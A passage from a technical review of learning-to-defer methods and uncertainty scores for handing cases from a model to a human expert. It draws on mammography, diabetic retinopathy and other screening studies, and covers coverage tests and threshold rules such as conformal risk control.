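If a person's skill follows neither pattern, a designer can estimate it from records of their decisions. Learning to defer, a term introduced by Madras and colleagues, means training the handover rule on the errors of both the model and the person who takes over. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The software is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment, so an ordinary trigger would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the software should defer at a lower level of uncertainty.

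Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers. One task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and the "person" was a second model that also knew whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To make this person inconsistent, they flipped 30% of its answers for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The best combination of the two still beat either alone. The learned rule deferred more often on older defendants, where the person was reliable, and less often on younger ones. A pair of thresholds on the first model's probability alone could not have done this, because the person's errors depended on age.

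We can infer little about real courts from the size of that benefit, because knowing that a defendant reoffended violently gives away the answer, and no judge has such information in advance. But the thresholds failed for a reason that applies to any uncertainty score computed from the model's predictions alone.

Mozannar and Sontag turned the idea into a simple training method. They add a "hand over" output to a neural network's outputs for the possible answers. On every training example, the method raises the output for the right answer, and if the person also got that example right, it raises the "hand over" output too. The outputs sum to one, so raising one leaves less for the others. The system hands over if the "hand over" output is the largest, and otherwise gives the answer with the largest output.

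Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this method finds the best possible rule when handovers carry no penalty. If the person is right with probability *m*, the output for each answer settles at that answer's probability divided by 1 + *m*, and the "hand over" output at *m*/(1 + *m*). For input A and the person with the radar screen, *m* is 0.92. The outputs are then about 0.36 for "clear", 0.16 for "obstacle" and 0.48 for "hand over", so the system calls the person. The system needs only a record showing that this person does well on inputs like A, not the radar reading itself.

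An alternative is to train one network for the task and another to predict whether the person will be right, and then hand over when the second is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this is wasteful when the model is small or the data are scarce, because the first network is trained on cases that could be left to the person. They simulated an expert who classified photographs perfectly in five of ten categories and guessed in the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint method was 70.12% accurate, against 62.33% for the two separate networks.

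Mozannar and Sontag also used labels that crowdworkers had given to 10,000 small photographs. They sampled from these labels to simulate a typical annotator, who was right 95.22% of the time overall but only 91.0% of the time for cats. Few organizations have human answers for all of their training data, so they used the labels on half of these photographs to predict where the annotator would err on the other 50,000 training images. The resulting system was 96.29% accurate, compared with 95.09% for the two-network approach.

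That gain of 1.2 fewer errors per 100 images took roughly 28 more handovers, since the joint method kept about 52% of the images and the two-network approach kept about 79%. The trade is worthwhile only if a handover counts as less than about 0.043 errors. If it counted as 0.05 errors, the two-network approach would have been slightly better, although neither method was trained with that value. Comparisons of deferral methods should therefore include the number of handovers as well as the accuracy.

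Combining a model and a person can also produce a system that is less fair than either alone. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two-network approach combined them, the gap rose to 0.449. A reviewer therefore has to test the whole system, even when the person is fair.

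### People change during the day

These methods assume that a person's skill stays fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an earlier study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy women early in the morning but 71.70% late in the morning. If a person's overall error rate rose by a similar amount, from 17% to 28%, the expected loss from a handover with *k* = 0.05 would rise from 0.22 to 0.33. A case on which the model has a 30% chance of error should then go to the person early in the morning but stay with the model late in the morning.

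Mou and colleagues make *H* depend on time as well as on the input. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and uses that history to decide on the next handover. Once deployed, it can update the history only from cases it handed over, and only if someone later checks the answers. It outperformed methods that ignore time on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, although for the photographs their accuracy was based on records of real annotators.

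Other recent work deals with several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets the penalty at 1 for an error and 0.05 for each consultation, before rescaling, the same values as in the obstacle example. It builds three experts from real human labels and adds noise so that each is good at different categories. The system learned to send images to experts suited to them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists further work on experts who were absent from training, and on saving money by asking only some experts to label each training example.

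The need for data remains the main obstacle. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the designer has the experts' answers on labeled examples and that conditions stay the same once the system is in use. It states that its analysis does not cover missing annotations, changes in the experts' behavior or limits on their availability.

### How people do on the cases that models find uncertain

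Without such data, a designer has to guess whether people are still good at cases that are hard for the model. Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence, because radiologists have already read every mammogram in the archives. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 exams. The researchers simulated a system that decided alone when its uncertainty was low and otherwise sent the exam to two radiologists. Their best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average predicted probability of cancer, which measures total uncertainty.

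The system sent 61.9% of exams to the radiologists. It found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read everything, and it recalled about as many women for further tests. The model was much better at telling cancers from healthy tissue on exams where its predictions were certain. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random cancer above a random healthy exam, was 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones.

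The comparison with radiologists within each group matters more for choosing a trigger. On the certain exams, the model found 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists 88.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the uncertain exams, the model found fewer cancers than the radiologists at the same false-alarm rate, according to a trade report on the study, *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*. So the radiologists' advantage was concentrated where the model was uncertain, which is what a total-uncertainty trigger needs.

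*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in German data. On exams from two clinics not included in the model's training data, the average radiologist found 87.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of healthy women. The model alone found 84.6% and cleared 91.3%. When the model decided only the exams it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, both rates were higher than the radiologist's alone, by 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points respectively. The combination differs from the radiologist only on the exams the model decided, so the model must have been better on those, despite being worse overall.

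Both studies probably overstate the radiologists' accuracy. In the Dutch data, radiologists had caught 332 of the 366 cancers at screening. The German data included only cancers caught at screening, so a cancer that everyone missed could not count against the radiologists. Both studies also reused old decisions from a time when radiologists read every exam. According to the trade report, such data cannot show how radiologists would behave with a different mix of cases. Vara, which developed the German system, funded the German study and employed several of its authors.

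In dermatology, the answer is less clear. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, trained models to recognize malignant skin lesions. The best model had an error rate of 7.4% on all cases, and 2.5% on the rest if it passed on the 20% it was most uncertain about. It follows that the model was wrong on about 27% of the cases it passed on. With *k* = 0.05, handing over those cases would be worthwhile on average only if clinicians erred on fewer than 22% of them.

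No clinician reviewed the flagged cases, so nobody knows whether clinicians would do better on them, and there is some reason to doubt it. Koole and colleagues set aside 3,289 lesions that the original sources had labeled indeterminate, meaning that even clinicians could not clearly call them benign or malignant. All five uncertainty methods they tested gave these lesions a higher average uncertainty than ordinary test cases. At least some of the lesions with high model uncertainty are therefore also hard for clinicians, and a second look at the same photograph may add little for those.

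A designer can check where people do better than the model before deployment by giving them a sample of cases with both low and high model uncertainty, with the information they would have in practice, and comparing their errors with the model's. This comparison is harder after deployment, when people see only the cases that the system hands over.

### Deferring during a course of treatment

A treatment decision today affects which decisions the doctor will face later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) studies a system that recommends treatment step by step and can hand any step to a clinician. The system compares deferring now with deferring one step later, including the effects of possible handovers after that. Waiting until the patient is visibly worse may be too late. In a simple simulation, a version that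 considered only the immediate result deferred once the patient had reached the bad state, while the full version deferred several states earlier.

The system estimates how patients respond to treatment and samples many plausible versions of that response. For each version, it checks whether deferring now would improve the long-term outcome by more than a fixed penalty for deferring. It defers if this holds in a large enough share of the versions. Unlike a comparison of expected losses, this rule considers how often a handover would help but not how much. If a handover would help in only 5% of the versions, the system won't defer unless the threshold is below 5%, even if the handover would prevent a disaster in those versions.

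Joshi and colleagues tested the method in a diabetes simulator and on records from 32,960 people with HIV. In the simulator, they gradually changed each patient's metabolism over the day, so that the automated treatment suited them less and less. On the simulator's measure of outcomes, the automated treatment alone scored 13.2 and a simulated clinician scored 34.2. The combination scored 36.9, deferring to the clinician 39.6% of the time. In one of the two HIV studies, the combination deferred 34.2% of steps and did about as well as the expert treatment, scoring 14.8 against the expert's 14.1. When they used a single version of the dynamics, which ignores epistemic uncertainty, the combination's score fell to 9.3 in that study but barely changed in the diabetes simulator.

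Once the system has decided to defer, it splits the variance of the predicted outcome into its two sources to help the clinician understand why. For one diabetes patient, the total variance at the first handover was 3,418, of which only 34, or 1%, was epistemic. Joshi and colleagues conclude that more data would not have helped much and that the case may call for careful treatment beyond the usual practice. They suggest that if the epistemic part is large in a rare case, the clinician might consult several experts or try an experimental treatment.

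An epistemic trigger with a high threshold could have missed this patient, even though the clinician's treatment was far better than the automated one. This can happen because the variance split describes how predictable the outcome is, while a handover helps when the clinician would choose a better treatment. The 1% epistemic share may also be too low. Joshi and colleagues kept one estimate of the underlying parameters fixed when they drew their versions of the dynamics, so the epistemic part leaves out any uncertainty about those parameters.

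### When neither the system nor the person does well

Sometimes *T*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) + *k* are both high, and choosing the lower one still leads to a bad decision. The system then needs a third option, such as slowing down, stopping or ordering another test. Each of these has an expected loss, which includes the delay or the price of the test and the errors that remain afterward. The system should compare that loss with *T*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) + *k*.

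Suppose the vehicle can slow down as it approaches input A. The delay adds a loss of 0.04, and the closer image reduces the chance of error to 0.08, for a total expected loss of 0.12. The expected loss is 0.30 for acting at once and 0.35 for calling a person who sees only the same image, so the vehicle should slow down. For B, a closer image does not help if the models have never learned the shape, and slowing down would have an expected loss of 0.34. Handing over to a person who knows the shape has an expected loss of 0.174. If nobody available recognizes the shape, the vehicle might pull over and wait until the road is plainly clear, which has an expected loss of 0.20 and would be better than either acting or handing over.

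The source of the uncertainty helps identify which of these options to consider. A new measurement may help if the uncertainty is aleatoric, and someone with different experience may already know the answer if it is epistemic.

In medicine, the third option is often a test that the model cannot order. In the melanoma example of Madras and colleagues, the doctor can run extra tests after the software declines to decide a case. Leibig and colleagues describe a commercial system that looks for women who might benefit from an MRI or ultrasound scan even though two readers have cleared their mammograms. For a suspicious skin lesion, the reference test is a tissue sample, which is more reliable than a photograph but invasive.

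These tests change the value of *H*. If the doctor can order a scan, their expected loss should include the cost of the scan and the errors that remain after it. An experiment that shows doctors only the original image will then underestimate what a handover can achieve. Assuming a scan that the clinic cannot provide in time makes handovers look better than they are.

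## Estimating total uncertainty and testing whether it catches errors

The rules above treat the total uncertainty *T* as known, but the system has to estimate it. A poor estimate can send the wrong cases to a person, so a designer has to choose an estimation method and test whether its scores identify the cases the system gets wrong.

### Computing the score

Every method scores total uncertainty by averaging its predictions for an input, then taking either the entropy of the average or one minus its largest probability. The methods differ in where the predictions come from, which determines what the score can miss.

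A single network's score is the entropy of its own output. Band and colleagues treat this as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty alone, because a network with fixed weights cannot represent uncertainty about those weights. One network would have been enough for input A, the familiar shadow. But for input B, the unfamiliar shape on which the five networks disagreed, a designer who had trained only one network would have had a three-in-five chance of getting a risk of error of 0.02, when the average over all five is 0.30.

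Dropout sampling gets several predictions from one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, running each input through the network several times with different units switched off and averaging the predictions. Band and colleagues use five runs. The spread between runs captures some epistemic uncertainty, but every run uses a variant of the same trained network. If that network gives 0.02 for input B, its variants may all stay close to 0.02. Toure and Stephens (2026) warn in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that dropout can underestimate uncertainty and leave regions of unjustified confidence.

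An ensemble's members can differ more than this, because each one trains separately. The ensemble still misses any error that all its members share, for example because they trained on the same mislabeled images. It also multiplies the computing time for training and prediction.

Variational methods learn a range of plausible values for each weight and draw a new set of weights for every run. How much epistemic uncertainty they capture depends on how well those ranges match what the data support. Exact ranges are too hard to compute for a neural network, so these methods approximate them.

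### The coverage test

The standard test uses cases with known answers that the model has not seen in training. The designer sorts them by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones as if a person had taken them, and measures the model's errors on the rest. Repeating this with more cases removed each time gives a curve of errors against coverage, the share of cases left to the model.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong. Handing over 200 cases at random would remove about 20 errors, and the error rate on the remaining cases would stay at about 10%. If the 200 most uncertain cases include 60 of the errors, the rate on the other 800 falls to 5%. With a perfect ranking, handing over 100 cases would remove every error. If the error rate on the remaining cases rises as more are handed over, the uncertainty score is worse than random, because it selects too many cases the model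 would have got right.

Besides the area under this curve, another common summary is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. This probability is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

The test uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged, so a good curve does not show that a score of 0.15 means a 15% chance of error. The test also counts only the errors on cases the system keeps, as if the person made none, so a designer still needs a separate estimate of *H*, the person's expected loss.

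### The retina-screening benchmark

Band and colleagues made an early and influential case for total uncertainty. They want a model's uncertainty to track its errors, and either source can cause an error, so they use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty.

The main dataset, EyePACS, has 35,126 training images and 42,670 test images of retinas, mostly from screening in the United States. A medical expert graded each image from 0, for no diabetic retinopathy, to 4, for the most advanced form. The models had to detect grade 2 or above, the point at which guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist. About one image in five was graded 2 or above, and some of the expert labels were wrong.

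The dropout network classified 90.9% of all ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose to 97.4% when the most uncertain half were referred, and to 98.1% when 70% were referred.

Band and colleagues then tested the models on more severe disease than they had trained on, removing grades 3 and 4 from the training images and testing on 3,524 images with those grades. With dropout, accuracy on the remaining images reached 100% when about half had been referred. A single network needed a referral rate almost 20 percentage points higher. Every image in this test shows disease, so every error is a missed case. The dropout network therefore missed no cases in the half of the images where it was most certain, while the single network missed some cases with high confidence.

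This supports including epistemic uncertainty in the score, but only if the estimate is good. Several variational methods also include it, but they did worse than the single network on the same test.

The other shift was to a different country. Band and colleagues tested the EyePACS models on 2,929 images from APTOS, a dataset collected in India with different cameras and more visual noise. The table gives accuracy and AUC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Each cell shows three percentages: with no images referred, with 50% referred and with 70% referred.

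| Test images and method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, single network | 88.6, 95.9, 96.5 | 87.4, 91.1, 94.9 |
| EyePACS, dropout | 90.9, 97.4, 98.1 | 91.4, 95.3, 97.4 |
| EyePACS, ensemble of three | 90.3, 97.2, 97.9 | 90.3, 91.7, 95.0 |
| APTOS, single network | 86.2, 87.6, 85.4 | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 |
| APTOS, dropout | 86.8, 88.1, 88.2 | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 |
| APTOS, ensemble of three | 87.5, 92.4, 90.1 | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 |
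| APTOS, variational ensemble | 87.0, 93.7, 94.0 | 93.2, 94.9, 94.2 |

Referral substantially lowered AUC on the Indian images for most methods, although accuracy usually rose a little. With dropout, referring 70% of the Indian images left about 104 errors among the remaining 879, compared with about 116 under random referral. Experts would have read about 2,050 images to remove about 12 more errors than random referral would. On the EyePACS images, the same referral rate left about 240 errors, compared with more than 1,100 under random referral.

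AUC can fall sharply while accuracy stays high if the remaining errors are mainly in one group. Suppose the system keeps 900 healthy eyes and 100 diseased ones. It scores all the healthy eyes near zero and 20 of the diseased eyes near one, but it scores the other 80 diseased eyes near zero too, mixed at random with the healthy ones. Accuracy is 92% because most of the eyes are healthy, but the AUC is only about 60% and the system has missed four in five of the diseased eyes. A screening program should therefore count missed disease directly.

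A standard check of performance without referral would not have revealed that the models' uncertainty scores were much less useful on the Indian images than on the EyePACS images. Britain's National Health Service recommends that automated screening find at least 85% of disease and correctly clear at least 80% of healthy eyes. Only the dropout methods met that standard on the EyePACS images, while essentially all the methods met it on the Indian images. A hospital that relied on this check alone might have concluded that the models worked better in India.

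The variational ensemble in the last row was an exception, because referral improved both of its figures on the Indian images. On the EyePACS images, it was less accurate than dropout at every referral rate in the table. The best method on familiar images may therefore not be the best elsewhere.

### The same test with a newer model

RETFound is a large network, pretrained on retinal images, that other developers can adapt to particular tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) left RETFound unchanged and trained several kinds of small final layer on its output. The kind that did best on the APTOS images was designed to become less certain as an input gets further from the training data.

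This model classified 366 images, 154 of which showed disease that needed referral. It missed 3 diseased eyes and raised 30 false alarms. After it deferred the 73 images with the highest predictive entropy, the remaining 293 included no missed disease and 14 false alarms. The deferred images therefore included 19 of the 33 errors, compared with the six or seven that 73 randomly chosen images would include on average.

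The system missed none of the about 129 diseased eyes it kept, but that is still compatible with a true miss rate of around 2%. Mardhani also selected this version of the model for its high sensitivity and reported results on validation images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Most of the improvement over an ordinary final layer came before any deferral, when the number of missed diseased eyes fell from 17 to 3.

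Mardhani also checked whether simply lowering the probability at which the model reports disease would eliminate the misses. It did, but it produced 67 false alarms, so 221 patients would go to a specialist. With deferral, the system sends 143 patients to a specialist and 73 images to a person. If that person makes no errors, they refer another 25 patients, for a total of 168. Deferral therefore avoids 53 unnecessary appointments but requires a person to read 73 images, which is worthwhile if reading an image takes much less time than seeing a patient.

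DDR, a larger dataset, was harder. Mardhani trained a variational final layer on DDR images and tested it on 1,878 others, where it missed 129 diseased eyes and raised 307 false alarms. Deferring the 375 images with the highest entropy, a fifth of the test set, left 72 misses and 194 false alarms. Deferring the same number by mutual information, the epistemic score, left 83 misses and 223 false alarms. Deferral by entropy therefore caught 170 errors and deferral by mutual information caught 130, compared with about 87 for a random choice. Total uncertainty was clearly the better trigger, but the system still missed about one in ten of the diseased eyes it did not defer.

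The worst result came from using the model that had missed only 3 diseased eyes on the APTOS images before any deferral on DDR images without retraining. It missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Deferring the fifth of images with the highest entropy still left 519 misses, more than the roughly 493 expected from deferring a random fifth. Entropy mostly flagged false alarms, which fell from 137 to 59, because the model classified many diseased eyes as healthy with high confidence. Deferring by variance, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, left 478 misses but removed so few false alarms that it caught fewer errors overall than random deferral would have.

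Given this failure and the one in Band and colleagues' country test, a hospital cannot assume that a model will be uncertain about unfamiliar patients just because its final layer was designed for that purpose. The hospital should run the coverage test on a sample of its own images with reliable diagnoses before letting the system decide any cases alone.

### Total against aleatoric and epistemic scores

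Hofman and colleagues compared all three kinds of score on the same predictions. They trained random forests of 20 decision trees on two datasets, one for predicting the type of forest at a location from map data and one for classifying poker hands. They measured the area under the curve of average loss against the share of cases kept, over three runs with 10,000 test cases each. Lower values are better. In every row below, the uncertainty score matches the penalty.

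| Task and penalty | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type, one per wrong answer | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Forest type, squared | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.412 |
| Forest type, logarithmic | 0.916 | 0.938 | 1.047 |
| Poker hands, one per wrong answer | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |
| Poker hands, squared | 0.286 | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| Poker hands, logarithmic | 0.736 | 0.925 | 0.884 |

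Total uncertainty performed best in all six rows, as the proposition about ranking by expected loss predicts. For forest types, its lead over the aleatoric score under the squared and logarithmic penalties was no larger than the variation between runs. The other leads were more substantial. With a penalty of one per wrong answer, the values are error rates averaged across all levels of coverage. On the poker hands, this average was about 50% higher with the aleatoric score than with total uncertainty, and about 25% higher with the epistemic score.

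The aleatoric score came second on forest types but last on poker hands, probably because Hofman and colleagues let the poker trees grow 20 levels deep and the forest-type trees only five. A deep tree tends to give a confident prediction even when other trees disagree with it, so the disagreement carries most of the useful information. A designer who uses only one source has to know in advance which one will be more informative, and that can depend on a detail such as tree depth.

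Total uncertainty's lead over epistemic uncertainty can also be very small. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on four sets of small photographs. They averaged accuracy over rejection rates from zero to half of the images. When the system answered with the ten networks' average prediction, accuracy was 90.23% using predictive entropy (total uncertainty) and 90.07% using mutual information (epistemic uncertainty). A variant of total uncertainty that compares every pair of networks gave 90.30%. For these models, choosing the epistemic score would reduce accuracy only slightly.

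They also tested systems that train ten networks but let only one answer. The best uncertainty measure for these systems was the average mismatch between that network's prediction and the predictions of all ten, which scored 88.24%. The entropy of the averaged prediction scored 88.12%, and the answering network's own entropy scored 87.50%. The measure should therefore describe the prediction that the system will act on. A system that already runs ten networks to compute its uncertainty should probably also use their average as its answer, since averaging improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

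### When the epistemic score finds errors better

The result of an earlier experiment by the same group seems to contradict the theory. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) used four ways of producing separate predictions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The total score is entropy, and the epistemic score is mutual information.

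| Source of the predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sampled by a noisy training process | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.758 |
| Dropout | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.791 |
| Ten last layers on one shared network | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.661 |
| Ten different networks | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.808 |

With the noisy sampling method, which applied only to the network's last layer, the epistemic score found errors better than the total (0.758 against 0.700). It did worse than the total with dropout (0.791 against 0.867) and with both kinds of ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured accuracy on the most certain images.

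In theory, total uncertainty ranks errors best when its probabilities are right. When they are wrong, one of its two parts can rank errors better alone. Suppose every network estimates a 0.30 chance of error for a group of familiar images, but only 5% of their answers are wrong. For a group of unfamiliar images, four networks estimate a 0.02 chance of error and a fifth estimates 0.82. The average is 0.18, and 25% of the answers are wrong. Total uncertainty sends the familiar images to a person first, even though fewer of those answers are wrong. The epistemic part is 0 for the familiar images and 0.128 for the unfamiliar ones, so an epistemic trigger correctly sends the unfamiliar images first.

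The epistemic trigger works better in this example because it leaves out the aleatoric estimate, which is wrong. Correcting the familiar images' aleatoric score from 0.30 to 0.05 would make the total rank the images correctly too. A trigger based on the total would then also hand over familiar images that really are ambiguous, which one based on the epistemic score can never do.

A poor estimate can also ruin the epistemic score. Ten last layers on one shared network all receive the same features, so they can disagree only about how to combine them. This probably explains why that method had the worst epistemic score in the table, at 0.661, although its total score was the best. Hofman and colleagues warn more generally that poor estimates of what the model has learned will make the ranking less clear.

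The epistemic score beat the total only where the total did unusually badly, and the epistemic score's 0.758 there is well below the 0.867 that the total achieved with dropout. Comparisons between rows are rough, because the four methods make different predictions and therefore different errors. Still, a designer who finds that the epistemic score catches more errors should first suspect the estimate of the total, and try correcting the probabilities or changing the method before dropping the aleatoric part.

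A mismatch between the score and the penalty can also make total uncertainty look worse than one of its sources. On the forest-type task, Hofman and colleagues also ranked cases by entropy, while the penalty was one for each wrong answer. The average error rate was then 0.234, compared with 0.225 for the aleatoric score that matched the penalty and 0.233 for the matching epistemic score. The matching score for total uncertainty gave 0.204. ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, so entropy may differ considerably from the probability of error there too.

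### Aiming handovers at dangerous classes

Some errors matter much more than others. In eye screening, calling a severe case healthy can cost a patient their sight, while the opposite error leads to an extra examination. Toure and Stephens therefore designed an epistemic score that responds to disagreement about the dangerous classes in particular. For class *k*, it is

*C<sub>k</sub>* = variance of *p<sub>k</sub>* / (2 × average of *p<sub>k</sub>*),

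where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of the class in each run of the model. Added up over all the classes, these scores come close to the mutual information.

Dividing the variance by the average probability keeps rare classes from having too little effect on the score. If a severe grade has an average probability of 0.06, the variance of that probability cannot exceed about 0.056, however much the runs differ. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, the score is about 0.021 for this grade but only 0.0025 for a grade with the same standard deviation and an average probability of 0.5.

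Toure and Stephens combined three retina datasets with 39,970 images, including EyePACS and APTOS, and counted the grades that need treatment as dangerous. They measured how many of the dangerous cases the system kept, rather than handing over, were called safe. They averaged this share over all levels of coverage, so a lower score is better. The results depended heavily on how the model produced its separate predictions.

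| Trigger | Variational model | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (total) | 0.604 | 0.249 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Largest *C<sub>k</sub>* among dangerous classes | 0.285 | 0.419 |
| Safe–dangerous confusion score | 0.416 | 0.197 |

The score in the last row rises when the runs move probability back and forth between a safe class and a dangerous one. It did best with dropout and with an ensemble of five networks, where its result was 0.223, compared with 0.354 for mutual information.

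Plain entropy did badly with the variational model but came second with dropout, well ahead of mutual information. Toure and Stephens explain that dropout's runs captured disagreement about rare grades poorly, while entropy still included the aleatoric part. For the most severe grade, the approximation behind *C<sub>k</sub>* passed their reliability check on 63% of the images with the variational model and on only 22% with dropout.

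Entropy's poor result with the variational model is also partly due to the measure of failure, which is the share of dangerous cases kept by the system that it calls safe. The test set had 1,777 dangerous cases, and with no handovers the model called 655 of them safe, or 37%. When the system handed over the fifth of all images with the highest entropy, the number called safe fell to about 413, but the share rose to 40%. The share rose because entropy had sent 42% of the dangerous cases to a person, including many that the model would have got right, which left the system with only about 1,030. The largest *C<sub>k</sub>* sent only 27% of the dangerous cases to a person, and the system called about 390 of the remaining 1,293 safe, or 30%.

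If the person makes no errors, the two triggers therefore miss about 413 and 390 dangerous cases, a difference of 6%, which is much smaller than the reported rates of 40% and 30% suggest. The entropy trigger also left about 1,000 errors of all kinds among the images the system kept, compared with about 1,100 for *C<sub>k</sub>*. A designer who cares about patients should count the misses out of everyone with dangerous disease, because a rate based only on the cases the system keeps leaves out the dangerous cases that a trigger sends to a doctor.

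The comparison also leaves out the most natural total score for this problem. When some errors do more harm than others, total uncertainty is the expected harm of the model's best action. If the model is about to call an eye safe, that is the averaged probability of a dangerous grade multiplied by the harm of missing it. Toure and Stephens tested entropy and the probability of any error, both of which give a confusion between two safe grades the same weight as a missed severe case. Their experiment shows that aiming the trigger at dangerous classes can help, but it doesn't show whether an epistemic score does this better than a total score that weights errors by their harm.

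## Setting the threshold and leaving time for the handover

A score that ranks cases well still needs a cutoff before it can trigger a handover. Suppose a screening program loses 50 units whenever the system clears a patient who has the disease, and 2 units for every case a person reviews. We assume at first that reviewers never miss the disease. Clearing a patient whose chance of disease is *p* has an expected loss of 50*p*, so review is better when 50*p* > 2, or when *p* is above 4%. Most patients just above this threshold are healthy, but reviewing them is still right because the loss from one miss equals the loss from 25 reviews.

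The arithmetic works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the disease occurs. If 10% of patients scored at 4% have the disease, the average loss from clearing one is 5 units, not 2. The program can correct the probabilities or move the cutoff. If the true rate were 2.5 times the score throughout this range, the right cutoff on the uncorrected score would be 1.6%.

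A program should check calibration near the threshold, because an average over all patients mostly describes people far from it. Among 200 patients scored at about 4%, about 8 should have the disease if the model is calibrated, compared with about 20 if the true rate is 10%. A sample of 20 patients would be too small to distinguish between these two rates.

### When reviewers cannot see every case

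Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients exceed the threshold but reviewers can see only 200. Reviewing a patient whose chance of disease is *p* saves an expected 50*p* − 2 units, or 13 units at 30% and 1 unit at 6%. The program should send reviewers the 200 patients with the largest expected savings. If reviewers do better on some cases, the expected saving has to account for that. If some reviews take longer, the program should rank patients by expected saving per minute, so a saving of 3 units in two minutes comes before a saving of 4 units in five.

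The other 100 patients might have chances of disease between 4% and 8%, with an average of 6%. Clearing them all would lead to six expected misses, a loss of 300 units, compared with 200 for reviewing them. A system that clears them anyway has raised its threshold to 8% without anyone deciding to. It should instead mark them as unreviewed and send them on, for example to the next shift, a repeat test or a specialist.

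Holding patients for the next shift is better than clearing them if the delay causes a loss of less than 1 unit per patient. But if 300 patients exceed the threshold every day, the queue grows by 100 a day, so the program needs more reviewers. An additional review of a patient at 8% prevents an expected loss of 4 units, so it is worth up to twice the usual price.

### A price, a fixed share or a guarantee

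A program that cannot quantify the harm of a missed case can review a fixed share of cases, such as the highest-scoring 20%. This makes the workload predictable and requires only a good ranking, not calibrated probabilities. The drawback is that the number of reviews stays the same when the number of sick patients changes. If the disease becomes twice as common, the program still reviews 20% of cases and misses more sick patients.

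Conformal risk control sets the cutoff from a sample of cases with known answers, so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is that the system may clear at most 5 diseased patients per 1,000 screened, and the program has diagnoses for 999 past patients. For each possible cutoff, it counts how many diseased patients the system would have cleared. It then chooses the highest cutoff for which

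(misses + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.005,

which allows four misses. The extra 1 treats the next patient as a miss in advance.

To see why this works, suppose we already knew the next patient's diagnosis and chose the highest cutoff with at most five misses among all 1,000 people. If the next patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, their chance of being one of those misses is at most 5 in 1,000. The cutoff that allows four misses among the 999 is never higher than this one, and lowering a cutoff cannot create a miss, so the same limit holds for the four-miss cutoff.

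The guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, but it holds only on average over many samples and patients. One unlucky sample can produce a cutoff with a miss rate above the limit, and the miss rate can be higher for some groups of patients than for others. With only 99 past patients, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1%. It also does not limit the workload. If the score is useless, the method meets the miss-rate limit by sending almost everyone to a person.

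The loss must also never rise when the system hands over more cases. Misses per patient screened meet this condition, but misses as a share of the diseased patients the system keeps can rise with more handovers, as they did in one of the retina tests above.

| Rule | What the designer sets | What has to be true | If the disease becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold | Prices of a miss and a review | Probabilities are right near the threshold | Reviews increase, if the scores keep up |
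| Fixed referral rate | Share of cases to review | Riskier cases score higher | Misses increase |
| Conformal risk control | Highest average miss rate | New patients resemble the sample | The guarantee no longer holds |

### Two scores and three policies

The choice of handover policy can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty score. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied a network that labels each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. One uncertainty score was the mutual information computed from 30 dropout runs, which measures epistemic uncertainty. The other was the variance between the network's predictions for six flipped or rotated versions of the image. Flipping or rotating an image doesn't turn a vessel into background, so disagreement between those predictions suggests an error.

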